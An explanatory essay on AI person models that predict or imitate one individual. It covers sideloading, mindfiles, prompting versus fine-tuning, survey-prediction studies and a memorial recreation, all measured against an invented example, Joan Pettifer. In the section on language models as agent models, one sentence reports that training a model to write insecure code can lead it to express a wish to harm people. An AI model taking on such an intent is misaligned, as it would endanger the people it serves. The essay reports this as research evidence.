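# Whether an AI system can represent a particular person without simulating their whole mind

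## What it means for a system to represent a person

A person model is a computer system that predicts or reproduces what one particular person would say, like or decide. Much of the literature calls such a system a digital twin. Most current ones combine a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, with a personal record, which is stored data about that person, such as letters, interviews, survey answers, purchases and photographs. A person model that answers or decides in someone's place is a proxy. Companies already sell person models of dead relatives, some bioethicists want to use person models to infer which treatment an incapacitated patient would choose, and social scientists are testing whether such models can stand in for survey respondents. Nobody has settled how much of a person a model must represent before its answers deserve trust, or whether it must simulate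 the person's whole mind.

In an invented case, Joan Pettifer, a retired land surveyor, dies and leaves thirty years of email, diaries and photographs, which her children load into a person model. They ask when she first went to Lisbon, which a search could answer because the date is in a diary. They ask what she would have thought of the new bypass, which she never wrote about, so the system has to extrapolate from what she wrote about two others. They also ask whether to sell the house to a neighbour she quarrelled with in 2009 and, as far as anyone knows, forgave. The archive might contain every fact relevant to the sale and still not show what she would have concluded from them. Writing a letter of condolence in her manner is a different task, and the system could do it beautifully while being wrong about her view of the bypass.

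### Source and organisation

People often confuse two questions about a system like Joan's. The question about its source is whether the builders started from records of what she said and did or from a scan of her brain. The question about its organisation is whether her memories, beliefs, feelings, motives and learning affect one another in the running system as they did in her. If they do, the system is an integrated mind simulation. A brain emulation, which copies the structure and activity of a brain, would be one way to build such a simulation.

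In a lecture on archiving human personalities, the sociologist William Sims Bainbridge (2006) distinguished two approaches by their sources of information. The neuro-structural approach charts the connections between neurons. The behavioural approach records words, actions, physiological reactions and anything else an observer can detect. He suspected, "without complete confidence", that the neural approach would yield nothing until it was fully mature, because researchers might be unable to interpret any single connection without modelling all the others. Behavioural records would give a poor likeness at first and a better one each year.

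The type of data used to build a system, whether brain scans or records, doesn't determine whether it reproduces a person's mind or only mimics their behaviour. A program could use a scan of Joan's brain only to guess whether she was left-handed. And a system trained only on records might develop something like a mind's organisation, because a mind produced the records. A program that has to predict Joan's next sentence across thirty years of email will do better with a compact representation of her temper and convictions than with a list of her favourite phrases. The essay *Meta-Learning Information-Maximizing Personality Surveys* conjectures that language models already work this way, probably representing personality, aesthetic taste and morality as a position in a space of few dimensions, which they learn because it helps them predict what specific authors write. "Sideloading", the attempt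 to rebuild a person from records inside a language model, is based on the hope that they do.

The conjecture is plausible, but it accounts for only part of an integrated mind. Joan's grudge affected how she read her neighbour's letters, and reading them that way strengthened the grudge. A coordinate that marks her as slow to forgive would help a system predict her tone, but it wouldn't by itself reproduce the way her grudge and her reading reinforced each other.

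### From archives to language models

Archives of individual lives existed well before any software could use them to converse. In 2001 the computer scientist Gordon Bell began MyLifeBits, an experiment in storing a lifetime. According to Microsoft, where he worked, the archive held his articles, books, letters, memos, photographs, home movies, videotaped lectures and voice recordings, and later his phone calls and instant messages. Jim Gemmell and Roger Lueder wrote software to annotate, cluster and search it all. The software could find what Bell had kept but did not try to answer as he would. Bainbridge sought information that people's documents don't record. He drew 2,000 predictions from about 20,000 written replies to an online question about the coming century, and asked people to rate how good and how likely each one was. By 2006, he had enough such modules, on subjects from food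 to beliefs to emotions, to present 22,000 items to one person and collect 44,000 ratings. He wanted to capture people who might die soon and worry afterward about "re-animating them at a later time". In *Personality Capture and Emulation*, Bainbridge (2013) gathered pilot studies and prototype programs for the same purpose.

The entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt calls the archive a "mindfile" and the software that would animate it "mindware". According to Hiscott's *Martine Rothblatt explains the future of mindclones*, mindware would think and feel as a human mind does, and would set its own parameters, like the sliders in editing software, to match the mindfile. The data would be a person's records, but the software organising them would itself be a mind. In Terasem's *Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness* (2024), Matthew Stevenson and Bainbridge describe using a chatbot instead. They copied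 the predictions that a person had rated as extremely positive into a text file, gave the file to ChatGPT and asked it questions. They call chatbots "a reasonable means for emulating the person documented in a mindfile", or on the way to becoming one. They also found that an archive can contain less information than its size suggests. An earlier website had shown each item as a grid of 64 possible answers, but many users' answers clustered in the four corners, as if they had only four choices.

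### What a language model does

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. In training, the model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the actual next token more probable. To write, the model draws a token from its probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

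*Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor* (Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani, 2026) explains how builders adapt a general model to an individual such as Joan. The simplest way is prompting, in which they add an instruction, and perhaps some of Joan's diaries, to the text the model has to continue. This leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Fine-tuning continues the training on Joan's own emails and diaries, which shifts the parameters towards her tone and preferences. Builders can also add retrieval, in which the system searches her archive at each question and places the passages it finds in the prompt.

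Whichever method they use, the model starts with a prior, which is what it would predict about people in general before it has any data on Joan. The prior fills any gaps in her archive. Annoni and colleagues give the example of a model of the philosopher Derek Parfit, asked for his favourite place to take photographs. If the answer is not in his personal data and cannot be inferred from them, the model will either indicate this or produce a plausible guess. Such a guess reads just like a memory, so Joan's children may mistake the usual view of the bypass among retired surveyors for hers. Individuation is the extent to which a model's answers follow the particular person rather than a typical person or a demographic type.

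### Four standards of faithfulness

How faithful the system must be depends on its purpose. Bainbridge advised archivers to concentrate on what a well-defined goal requires, giving a professional's expertise and a dancer's moves as examples. Joan's children want their system to meet four standards. People who knew her should recognise her in it. It should predict her answers to new questions and apply her reasons to situations she never faced. She should also have authorised it to speak for her.

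Recognition can be tested with a variant of the Turing test. Annoni and colleagues propose showing people who know someone well a set of messages, some from the person and some from the model, and asking who wrote each one. If the judges can't reliably tell, the model passes the test for that kind of message. In a similar trial they cite, researchers fine-tuned a model on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's philosophical writings, put ten questions to both Dennett and the model, and collected four unedited answers from the model to each. Annoni and colleagues report that experts on his work and readers of a philosophy blog could largely tell which answers were Dennett's.

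A person who is alive is the best judge of whether a system represents her, but people differ in how readily they accept that something sounds like them. A personality questionnaire that someone fills in about herself also arguably measures her self-image, as Bainbridge observed, rather than what she is like. Ratings by people who know her well may be more objective. Joan's system could therefore match everything she said about her own patience and still seem unlike her to her daughter.

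Researchers test prediction with held-out questions, which the person has answered but whose answers the model hasn't seen. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) did this with 1,052 American adults. Each participant talked for about two hours with an automated voice interviewer and then completed the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire on topics such as politics, religion and family. The researchers gave a language model one participant's interview and some of that participant's survey answers, and had it predict the rest. They dropped test questions that overlapped in substance with the interview or with other survey items, so that the model couldn't answer by repeating what the participant had already said.

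The best of these prompted models picked the participant's actual answer 72.8% of the time. That figure means little without knowing how accurate a system would be with no information about the individual, and how consistently participants repeat their own answers. The common-answer baseline, which gives everybody the sample's most frequent answer, was right 59.3% of the time. A model that had only demographic facts such as age, sex and race reached 60.4%, so it hardly told individuals apart. When participants were asked the same questions again two weeks later, they repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time, a measure called retest agreement. The best prompted model therefore covered about two thirds of the distance from the common-answer baseline to retest agreement. This fraction is more informative than the 72.8% alone, and lower than the 92% that comes from dividing 72.8 by 79.5.

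Retest agreement, which is how often a person gives the same answer when asked again, is a benchmark for a model's accuracy but not a strict upper limit. Suppose Joan would answer yes to a question on eight days out of ten and no on the other two. If her answers on two days are independent, they agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A model that always says yes will match her on 80% of days. It predicts her answer better than her own answer from another day does, because it leaves out her wavering.

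Joan is dead, but her family could test the system by withholding the diaries from her last two years and asking it about matters she settled in them. Retest agreement would be harder to measure, because they would need questions that she happened to answer twice.

A model can make correct predictions for the wrong reasons. In an example from Annoni and colleagues, a model might correctly predict that Parfit enjoyed photography, but only because many men of his background do. If his love of it grew out of repeated trips to Venice, they want the memory of those trips to play a causal role in the model's answer, as it would have in his. One test is to remove the trips from the record and see whether the answer changes. A more demanding test changes the situation and leaves the record alone. Joan opposed two bypasses. If she did so because both ran through wetland, a faithful system should predict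 that she would favour a third that spares the wetland, but it should not if she simply hated traffic. A system that has learned only that Joan opposes bypasses will score well on the held-out diaries but fail when a new road differs in the way that mattered to her.

Authorisation depends on whether Joan agreed to be represented, for which decisions, and whether she later withdrew her agreement. Unlike the rest, it cannot be tested by measuring the system's output. If her old firm trained a model on her work email without asking, the model might predict her professional judgement very well, but it would have no standing to sign anything in her name. If she signed a form appointing a model that predicts her badly, that model would have her authority and still misrepresent her.

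In practice, too, a system can meet one standard without meeting another. Park and colleagues also trained decision trees, a statistical method that sorts people by a series of yes-or-no splits, on demographics and survey answers. The trees scored 72.6% on the held-out questions, practically level with the language model, although they had the advantage of learning from other participants' answers to the same questions. But a decision tree can't write a sentence, so no friend would recognise the person in it. Predicting a person well in one area doesn't guarantee predicting them well in another, either. When participants played economic games for real money, the models with interviews and surveys did no better than those with demographics alone. Their average errors were 0.29 and 0.27 respectively, compared with 0.21 when participants' second round of choices was used to predict their first.

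A system's answers can also seem right individually but be inconsistent with one another, so that together they don't represent any one person. *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?* (2025) uses short surveys to find out what simulated agents prefer and how open they are to persuasion, then has agents talk to each other. Two agents with opposed preferences and little openness should end up disagreeing. In the paper's leading example they end up agreeing, and the conversation seems natural to anyone who hasn't seen the surveys. These were generic agents, not models of real individuals, so the result doesn't show that Joan's system would do the same, but it is a reason for her children to check whether its replies are consistent instead of judging each one alone.

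### The term "digital twin"

The usual name for these systems, "digital twin", suggests a closer match than any of these tests has found. Annoni and colleagues trace the term to engineering, and in particular to a 2010 NASA definition that described ultra-realistic simulations mirroring an air vehicle throughout its life. In engineering, a digital twin needs both a virtual model of a physical system and a continuous stream of data on the system's changes as they happen. A car's dashboard display qualifies because it updates from the car's sensors, but a static three-dimensional model of the car does not, however exact it is. A language model fine-tuned on someone's email is like the static model, because its parameters stay fixed after training while the person's mind keeps changing.

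This objection has less force for the dead, who have no new states to track. A version of it remains, though, because the builders must still decide which Joan to represent. She fought the first bypass at 45 but drove on it every day at 70. For a living person, the builders could keep adding new messages to a searchable archive, which would restore something like the engineer's data stream. Getting the right data into it would be harder. Engineers know which temperatures and pressures matter in a turbine and can fit sensors for them, but no sensor exists for what Joan thought and didn't write down. Annoni and colleagues add that people may behave differently when they know they are being recorded, so a fuller record could simply contain more of the self they choose to present.

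Annoni and colleagues distinguish three things "twin" could mean for a person, each more demanding than the last. On the weakest reading, the system's outputs resemble the person's. A stronger reading also requires the system to have access to the information that made the person who she was, and to act as one coherent agent at work, at home and among friends. The strongest also requires the system to have conscious experience that resembles hers. They conclude that current systems do not qualify as twins on any of these readings.

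The argument that an AI system can't represent a particular person is weakest against the least demanding standard of representation. It rests on the Dennett trial, published in 2024, which tested a single model, and on general points about missing data and the tendency of language models to state falsehoods with confidence. Those are good reasons for caution about any given answer, but they don't rule out a system that could pass the recognition test for a limited kind of message. Someone who only wants to know which novels Joan would have liked can also reasonably do without coherence across a whole life.

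Voinea and colleagues raised the opposite objection to "twin" in 2025. They argued that the word understates the ambition, since a twin is a closely related but different individual and the builders are aiming for the person herself. They proposed "AI Simulated Mind" instead. Annoni and colleagues think this name promises even more than "twin" does, and they see more merit in describing the systems as role-players, which perform a person as an actor performs a character.

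## How a language model is turned into a model of one person

Building a model of a person starts with sorting their records. Joan's thirty years of email contain her views on roads, but also several thousand messages about what time to meet, and the builder has to decide which emails help predict her. *Sideloading* (Turchin and Sitelew, 2024) ranks facts about a person by how well they predict that person's behavior. Age, birthplace, nationality, gender and mother tongue predict a good deal. The name of Alexey Turchin's literature teacher predicts little, because he remembers it only when someone asks, and a phone number he has forgotten predicts nothing.

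On this basis, they divide a record into core facts, which affect everyday behaviour; long-term memories, which come back when prompted; and historical facts, which the person has often forgotten. They don't load the historical facts into the model and only search them for new material worth adding.

Leaving out some true facts about a person can make a model more like them. Joan couldn't have said what she paid for a theodolite in 1994, so a system that quotes the price from her inbox is less like her. Turchin feels that his own model knows him better than he knows himself, because it can draw on many years at once. That may be useful to him, but his own memory doesn't work that way.

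### Prompting, retrieval and fine-tuning

Everything in the prompt can influence every word of the reply, and the builder can read the prompt, find the line behind a wrong answer and change it. The main limits are space and cost. By the summer of 2024 Google's Gemini could take in 2 million tokens, enough for many people's letters, but a longer prompt makes every reply more expensive. *OpenSideloading*, a guide to the method last updated in November 2025, estimates a cost of around $10 per answer for some setups. Models also don't use all parts of a long prompt equally well. Turchin and Sitelew put the core facts and rules first, because the models of the time retained early text better.

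With retrieval, the archive can be any size and keeps its original wording and dates, but the model works only with what the search finds. If Joan's children ask about selling the house to the neighbour, a search for "neighbour" and "house" will turn up the furious letters of 2009. It could easily miss a diary entry from 2014 that reads only "took Alan some plums". Turchin and Sitelew accept such gaps in long-term memory because people forget things too. But Joan tended to forget what no longer mattered to her, whereas a search misses whatever she worded differently.

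Fine-tuning can pick up habits that nobody thought to list, such as how soon Joan gets to the point, and it takes up no room in the prompt. But a builder can't look up where the model stores her view of bypasses, because training spreads her emails across billions of parameters. Correcting that view requires more training, which might alter her other views. The fine-tuning also can't be transferred to a better model later, while a file of facts in plain language can. Turchin and Sitelew prefer long prompts largely for these reasons. A builder can use all three methods together, for instance by fine-tuning for tone, keeping core facts in the prompt and searching the archive for details.

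### Memory and correction

A model's parameters stay fixed in use, so if Joan's daughter tells the system on Monday that the neighbour has died, its replies on Tuesday could still refer to him as alive. To prevent this, the builder has to save the news and include it in later prompts. One common method is to have the model summarise each conversation and store the summary. This saves space but loses the exact words, and any mistake in a summary becomes part of the record.

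Builders can also add steps that check a draft before anyone reads it. One step might compare the draft with the record, and another might replace phrases the person never used. Turchin and Sitelew ask the model to rate its confidence in each answer from 1 to 10 and explain the rating. Because the same model writes the answer and rates it, it can still give a high rating to an answer it made up.

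A living subject can reject an answer that nothing in the record contradicts, which these steps can't do. But subjects aren't neutral judges. Joan might have "corrected" a portrait of her temper that her family found exact. Turchin and Sitelew also warn of "chatification", in which people who talk to their own model at length begin to speak and think like it. The model then matches the person better partly because the person has changed.

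### Why a small record can go far

A few hundred facts cover very little of anyone's life, yet a model that has them can often make a fair guess at the rest, because the record only has to shift the model's prior towards one person. Statisticians have a formula for how far to shift it, called a shrinkage estimate because it pulls ("shrinks") the evidence about an individual towards the average:

estimate = w × personal evidence + (1 − w) × prior

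w = t / (t + s/n)

The personal evidence is the average of n observations of the person. The variance between people, t, measures how much people's true positions on the trait differ. The noise variance, s, measures how much single observations of one person vary around that person's true position.

If t = 1 and s = 4, a single remark is a poor guide to the person who made it. With one remark, w is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. With four it is 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5, and with 36 it is 1/(1 + 1/9), or 0.9. If retired surveyors average 5 on a scale of hostility to new roads and Joan's remarks average 7, the estimate for her is 5.4 after one remark, 6 after four and 6.8 after 36.

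The first few remarks reduce the error most. If the assumptions behind the formula hold, the expected squared error is t(1 − w), which falls from 1 with no remarks to 0.5 after four. Reducing it to 0.1 takes another thirty-two. Without the prior, a small record would be nearly useless, because taking a single remark at face value gives an expected squared error of 4, four times the error of ignoring Joan and guessing the average.

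Traits are also correlated, so one fact can improve many guesses. A letter about wetland is evidence about Joan's politics and her reading as well as her view of roads. Whether she forgave her neighbour is harder to predict from other facts, so a small record helps with that question only if it happens to contain the answer.

A more specific prior works less well for unusual people. Surveyors presumably differ from one another less than people in general do, so a builder who starts from surveyors should use a smaller t. If t is 0.5, four remarks get a weight of 0.33 instead of 0.5. The estimates improve on average, but the estimate for a surveyor who is unlike other surveyors moves closer to the surveyor average.

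This idealisation assumes that we know t and s and that the observations are independent, but twenty angry emails about one bypass in the same week are not. Language models need not weigh evidence this way at all. Turchin and Sitelew report that some facts seem to get too much weight and others too little. A minor memory mistakenly included in the list of core facts comes up too often in the answers. Turchin's model portrayed him as cruder and more aggressive than he is, and he suspects that stereotypes about his age and nationality had overwhelmed the details in his file.

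### Language models as models of agents

The formula would apply equally well to Joan's fondness for semicolons and to her convictions. Whether a language model picks up the convictions too depends on what it learns by predicting text. Andreas (2022) claims in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a model predicting a text sometimes infers an approximate, partial representation of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced it, and that this representation then influences what the model writes next, much as a writer's intentions influence her next sentence. The people who wrote the training text disagree with one another, but each document mostly comes from someone with a fairly coherent outlook, so working out that outlook improves the prediction.

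Andreas tested the idea on an invented encyclopedia with three types of author. Type A authors believe one set of statements, type B authors believe another, and type O authors believe everything in both sets, contradictions included. He generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each, without author labels, and trained a small neural network to predict the text. A simple classifier could then identify the author's type with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state partway through an article. When he set the network's starting state to its average over type A articles, it wrote type A statements 89% of the time. Because the articles contradicted each other, the network as a whole had no consistent set of beliefs, but he could make it write like an author who had one.

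He also collected evidence from larger models. Lin, Hilton and Evans had asked language models questions that people on the internet usually answer wrongly. When the prompt presented the answers as the considered work of a "Professor Smith", the share of truthful answers rose from about 38% to 58%, although the prompt contained no information about the questions. A prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered the share to below 20%.

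These experiments show only narrow aspects of belief and intention, as Andreas acknowledged. He pointed out that a human being's complete state would not fit into the few thousand tokens that models could then take in. Context windows have since grown hundreds of times longer. He also noted that language models lacked a mechanism for forming new long-term memories, and that they do a fixed amount of computation for each token, whereas planning can require an open-ended search. Developers now partly work around both limits by saving conversations and having the model write out its reasoning before it answers.

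Being able to read a person's traits from a model's internal state is limited evidence that the model has formed a picture of that person. In 2024 Chen and colleagues reported that simple classifiers, called probes, could read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from inside a Llama 2 model, with scores of 0.94 to 0.98. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared those scores with a simple baseline, which reached 0.92 to 0.98. The conversations were designed to display each attribute, so the information was already in the text and a high score didn't require the model to have formed any picture of its user. The same objection applies to the 98% in Andreas's encyclopedia, because the statements themselves largely reveal the author. The objection is much weaker against experiments that change the internal state and observe what the model then writes.

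Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, compressed a model's internal state after a conversation into 128 numbers and fed these into a second copy of the model, which had not processed the conversation. They trained the compression until the second copy answered questions about the user as the first one did. They could then edit the numbers to represent a different user. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, such edits flipped the targeted answer 78% of the time, compared with 13% for random changes of the same size. In one example, lowering the user's inferred income led the model to recommend cheaper travel. The edits also flipped answers about the other attributes 37% of the time.

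This is good evidence for Andreas's second claim, at least for coarse traits. It doesn't show that the model's inferences are correct, because Holmov and colleagues tried to recover what the model infers about a user, whether or not it is true. Their thirteen attributes, such as continent, gender and education, are also far cruder than anything Joan's children want to know. Probes trained on users who stated their attributes outright scored 0.98 or 0.99 on such statements but only about 0.4 on natural conversations. Telling a model that Joan is stubborn may therefore not have the same effect as showing it her letters, which is a reason for builders to do both.

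Some evidence suggests that models don't always use the beliefs and desires they are supposed to act on. In *Doing Things with Words* (2025), a model had to work out how events would affect simulated agents, which required information from earlier in the text, but it sometimes seemed to rely only on the most recent part. A model of Joan with this fault could start a conversation by answering as she would, then gradually begin to agree with whoever is talking to it.

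*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) extends Andreas's idea to chatbots. It proposes that a model first learns to simulate many characters, real and fictional, and that later training refines one of them, the helpful Assistant. Part of the evidence is that training a model to write insecure code can lead it to express a wish to harm people. That makes sense if the training changed the Assistant's character, but little sense if it taught only a coding habit. Anthropic, in a shorter account titled *persona selection model*, is less confident about how complete the explanation is and whether it will hold as the later training becomes longer and more intensive. If the proposal is broadly right, a builder who asks a chatbot to be Joan is asking the Assistant, itself a character, to play another character. Something like this happened to Turchin, whose model sometimes dropped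 his personality and answered as an AI assistant when he asked it complex questions.

### Sideloading a living person

Turchin and Sitelew define sideloading as making a digital model of a person during their life and improving it through their feedback. The name comes from Greg Egan's novel *Zendegi*, in which a father builds a model of himself to help his son after the father dies. Turchin and Sitelew distinguish sideloading from brain scanning and from reconstruction by a future superintelligence, neither of which relies mainly on the person's feedback.

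Turchin made a model of himself. Its prompt opens with a set of instructions, called a prompt-loader, that would work for anyone. The prompt-loader assigns the language model the role of a superintelligence that can model a person, then gives about thirty rules on where to look for facts, how to interpret them and how to reason before answering. The rules also require several streams of output, with the character's thoughts, actions and surroundings in different kinds of brackets. A thought that the model writes before an answer can then affect the answer.

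The prompt then gives the character a place, a time and a situation. Turchin found that an ordinary day works best, ideally with a call from a close friend. If the prompt says the character has just been resurrected, the model's output draws on science fiction, and the situation obscures the personality.

The facts file comes next. Turchin and Sitelew recommend at least 100 facts, and preferably 500, in order of importance. They add a year-by-year biography, short descriptions of friends and relatives, a list of words the person never uses, and samples of thoughts the person typed without censoring them. Chat logs go into a separate style file, and diaries and other memories go into a third. Turchin then talked to the model and corrected it. He fixed errors of fact by adding the correct facts, and errors of manner by adding examples or rules such as "be less rude".

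After about a month's work, he estimated that the model got 70% of facts about him right and captured 20% of his "vibe", his word for style and personality. It produced almost no original insights of the kind he hopes to have himself. He also guessed that the file held a tenth of what he could write down from memory given unlimited time. According to *OpenSideloading*, accuracy on facts can now approach 100%, while jokes and insights remain weak. But the fact test covers information in the person's own file, so a perfect score would show that the model can find and repeat what someone has written down, which Joan's children could do by searching the file.

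Turchin built the model, was its subject and judged the results, and he admits that he knew which questions to expect and had already written answers to them. His figures of 70% and 20% are one man's impressions of a model of himself. They are still some evidence of which aspects of a person are harder to model, because a builder who wanted to make his own method look good probably wouldn't have scored it near zero for insight.

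### The recreation of Igor Kiriluk

Igor Kiriluk, a Russian computational scientist and transhumanist, died suddenly in September 2022 at 47. In January 2026 people who had known him began building a model of him, which they describe in *Recreation of EA-Pioneer Igor Kiriluk*. They had about 2,000 pages of private messages and 1,300 pages of scientific publications, and his mother contributed memories, recordings and photographs. Together these made a mindfile of about 4,000 pages, or 3 million tokens. He had never kept a diary, so the builders had little record of thoughts he hadn't shared. Unlike Turchin, he also couldn't correct the model of himself.

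The builders wanted an agent that would pursue goals between conversations as well as answer messages. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write most of the software, and it also wrote the technical description that the post reproduces. According to that description, more than 25 subagents run in sequence to produce each reply. Each subagent is a small program that does one job and adds its result, usually about a paragraph of text, to the prompt for the final answer. The first ones load long-term memory and select relevant parts of the mindfile, which is too long for the model to process at once. Later ones generate a mood, background thoughts, signals from an imaginary body with Kiriluk's diabetes and varicose veins, and a decision whether to answer willingly, answer reluctantly or change the subject.

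Claude then plans the reply, Gemini writes it and Claude edits it, each in a separate call. The builders arrived at this arrangement by trial and error, after finding that Claude alone wrote text that was too tidy for Kiriluk and that Gemini alone drifted out of character.

The subagents resemble the parts of a mind, but they affect one another much less than those parts did in Kiriluk. His blood sugar could make him irritable, and his irritation could make him neglect his diet. The software uses a weighted random draw to choose when to mention diabetes, then blocks the subject for the next 25 replies to avoid repetition. If low blood sugar does make the character short-tempered, that is because the language model learned the connection from its training text.

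Memory caused the most trouble. In early versions, a friend could tell the system that one of Kiriluk's articles had come out months ago. The system would acknowledge this, then say in a later conversation that it ought to finish the article, because the mindfile still described it as unfinished. The builders added a file of about 900 lines that the system updates after each conversation and treats as more reliable than the mindfile. This fixed that fault, but the builders report that the system often forgets things and keeps returning to Kiriluk's unfinished PhD, and that someone has to correct errors by hand every day.

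The fix also changes what the system is a model of. After 22 days, the saved memories of its own conversations took up 1.8 megabytes, against 4.2 megabytes for the mindfile. At that rate the memories would outgrow the text about Kiriluk within two months, and where the two conflict, the newer material tends to override the older. A living man's later experience also outweighs his old letters, but he has lived through it, whereas language models wrote much of the system's newer material on his behalf. If they made an early mistake about his character, the system could later treat what they wrote as evidence that the mistake was true.

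Some close friends say they "feel him" in the replies. One of them, Sergey Kamenev, whose dream of such a model had prompted the project, praised how accurately it conveys his friend's style, slang and interests. Other people disliked it, and the builders think this was mostly because of their views on consciousness or their Christian beliefs. Here too the makers and their circle did the judging, and the post describes no blind comparison. The builders could use the archive to run one by holding back his last year of private messages and asking friends who hadn't seen them to tell his real replies from the model's.

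## Predicting a person's opinions and choices

A model's prediction of someone's survey answer is easier to check than a friend's feeling that a model resembles a dead man. Two research groups have checked such predictions for more than a thousand people each, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Park and colleagues found that a model can use a two-hour interview to predict much of what a person will say about politics, religion and family. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, found that giving a model over 500 of a person's past answers barely improved its predictions of their answers to new questions.

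### What an interview adds

The first version of the interview study, in 2024, had a headline result of 85%, the model's accuracy divided by retest agreement. In a 2026 revision, Park and colleagues use a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and compare several kinds of information about each participant. The table shows how often each method picked the participant's actual answer on 150 questions from the General Social Survey. It also shows that score as a share of retest agreement, and the share of the gap between the common-answer baseline and retest agreement that the method closed.

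| Information about the participant | Correct answers | Share of retest agreement | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (common-answer baseline) | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Short self-description | 59.7% | 75% | 2% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Interview and survey answers, with a fine-tuned model | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
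| Participant's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Dividing by retest agreement makes any method look good, because a method that ignores the individual already gets 75%. The last column is stricter because it counts only improvement over that method, as a share of the gap between it and retest agreement. Demographics closed only 5% of the gap, and the best prompted model closed 67%, or 13.5 of 20.2 points.

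Even the 67% figure may be too high. The survey answers in the prompt came from the same round of the study as the answers the model had to predict, so both could reflect the participant's mood at the time. Retest agreement compares answers given two weeks apart, so it lacks this advantage. When Park and colleagues scored the same predictions against the later answers, the best prompted model's score fell from 72.8% to 70.7%. If the common-answer baseline stayed near 59.3%, that model closed about 56% of the gap.

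The self-descriptions were almost useless for prediction. Participants wrote a paragraph about themselves as they might for a stranger, and one example mentions sports, travel, new restaurants and a close family, which would fit millions of people. Interviews and survey answers did equally well overall, but interviews better predicted answers about work, religion, class and well-being, while survey answers better predicted other attitudes.

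Most of the interview was unnecessary for this test. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell from 69.4% to 67.1%, preserving about three quarters of the interview's advantage over the common-answer baseline. Accuracy was 68.7% when they reduced each transcript to bullet points, which removed the participant's way of speaking, so the content of the answers mattered far more than the phrasing.

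A model can use an interview to answer a question by retrieving something the participant said while talking about another subject, or by inferring an answer the participant never gave. For example, if a participant mentions being a full-time student, the model can infer that she probably has no job and therefore no supervisor at work. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten.

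For the remaining half, the model presumably relied on its prior. If it did no better than the common answer there, it must have scored about 79.5% on the other half to average 69.4%, which happens to equal retest agreement. This calculation is rough because it assumes that both halves are equally predictable, and because Claude Opus 5.5 produced the estimates as well as the predictions. Still, it suggests that the model lost more accuracy to topics the interview didn't cover than to mistakes in interpreting it.

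The fine-tuned model in the table is Qwen3.5-27B, a much smaller model whose parameters anyone can download. With the interview and survey answers in its prompt, it scored 69.0% before fine-tuning. It scored 75.2% after the researchers trained it on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the test questions. When they trained it the same way with only demographics, it scored 62.2%, so the extra accuracy depended on detailed information about each person. Joan's children could use this method for the new bypass only if several hundred other people had given interviews and then said what they thought of the bypass.

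Three of the researchers have since founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour. They designed the study and collected the data before founding the company, but revised the paper afterwards.

### Personality traits and games for money

Park and colleagues also predicted participants' scores, from 1 to 5, on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The models saw no answers to questions about the trait they were predicting. Predicting the average score for everyone gave an error of 0.65 points, as did a model given demographics. Giving the model the interview reduced the error to 0.57, survey answers to 0.49 and both together to 0.47. Participants' own scores two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.30, so the best model closed about half the gap between 0.65 and 0.30.

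Predictions were much less accurate for the economic games. In one game, each of four players has $4 and can put any amount of it into a common pot, which the researchers double and split equally. Each dollar contributed returns only 50 cents to the player who put it in, so someone who cares only about their own earnings contributes nothing. Many people contribute anyway, and the task is to predict how much a particular person will put in.

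None of the prompted models did noticeably better than predicting the average choice in each game for everyone, which produced an error of 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. The richer records seemed to make predictions somewhat worse. The correlation between predicted and actual choices was 0.56 with demographics but between 0.45 and 0.50 with surveys or interviews. Participants' own choices in two rounds correlated at 0.90. Fine-tuning lowered the error to 0.24, but the fine-tuned model gave nearly everyone the same answer, so it was no better at telling people apart.

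People's choices were therefore consistent enough to predict, but the models couldn't predict them from what people had said about themselves. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how those values affect their behaviour when money or reputation is at stake. Joan's diaries could have the same weakness, containing a lot about forgiveness but giving little indication of whether she would have accepted less money to sell her house to the neighbour. The games involved a few dollars between strangers, though, so they are only loosely comparable to selling a house.

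### Nineteen new studies

Peng and colleagues started from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset in which about 2,000 Americans each answered 500 questions. More than half of the questions were about personality. The rest covered demographics, cognitive tests, economic preferences, well-known reasoning biases and prices. Toubia and colleagues, who built the dataset, had already reported that models based on it reached 72% accuracy, which was 88% of the rate at which people gave the same answers when retested. But they had not compared those models with models given only demographics.

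Peng's group invited the same people back for 19 new studies and preregistered them all, publishing the plans in advance. The studies had 1,784 participants and measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article, attitudes to hiring algorithms and interest in a job. GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, then answered the same questions as each participant. In one version it had the participant's full record, in another it had only 14 demographic facts, and in a third it had no information about the participant.

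| Information about the participant | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy here is one minus the average error, measured as a fraction of the scale's range. If a participant answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the model answers 6, the error is one sixth of the range and the accuracy is 0.833. On this scale, the model given the full record was off by about 1.5 points on average, and the model given no information about the person was off by about 1.6. The difference between using the full record and using demographics was too small to distinguish from chance.

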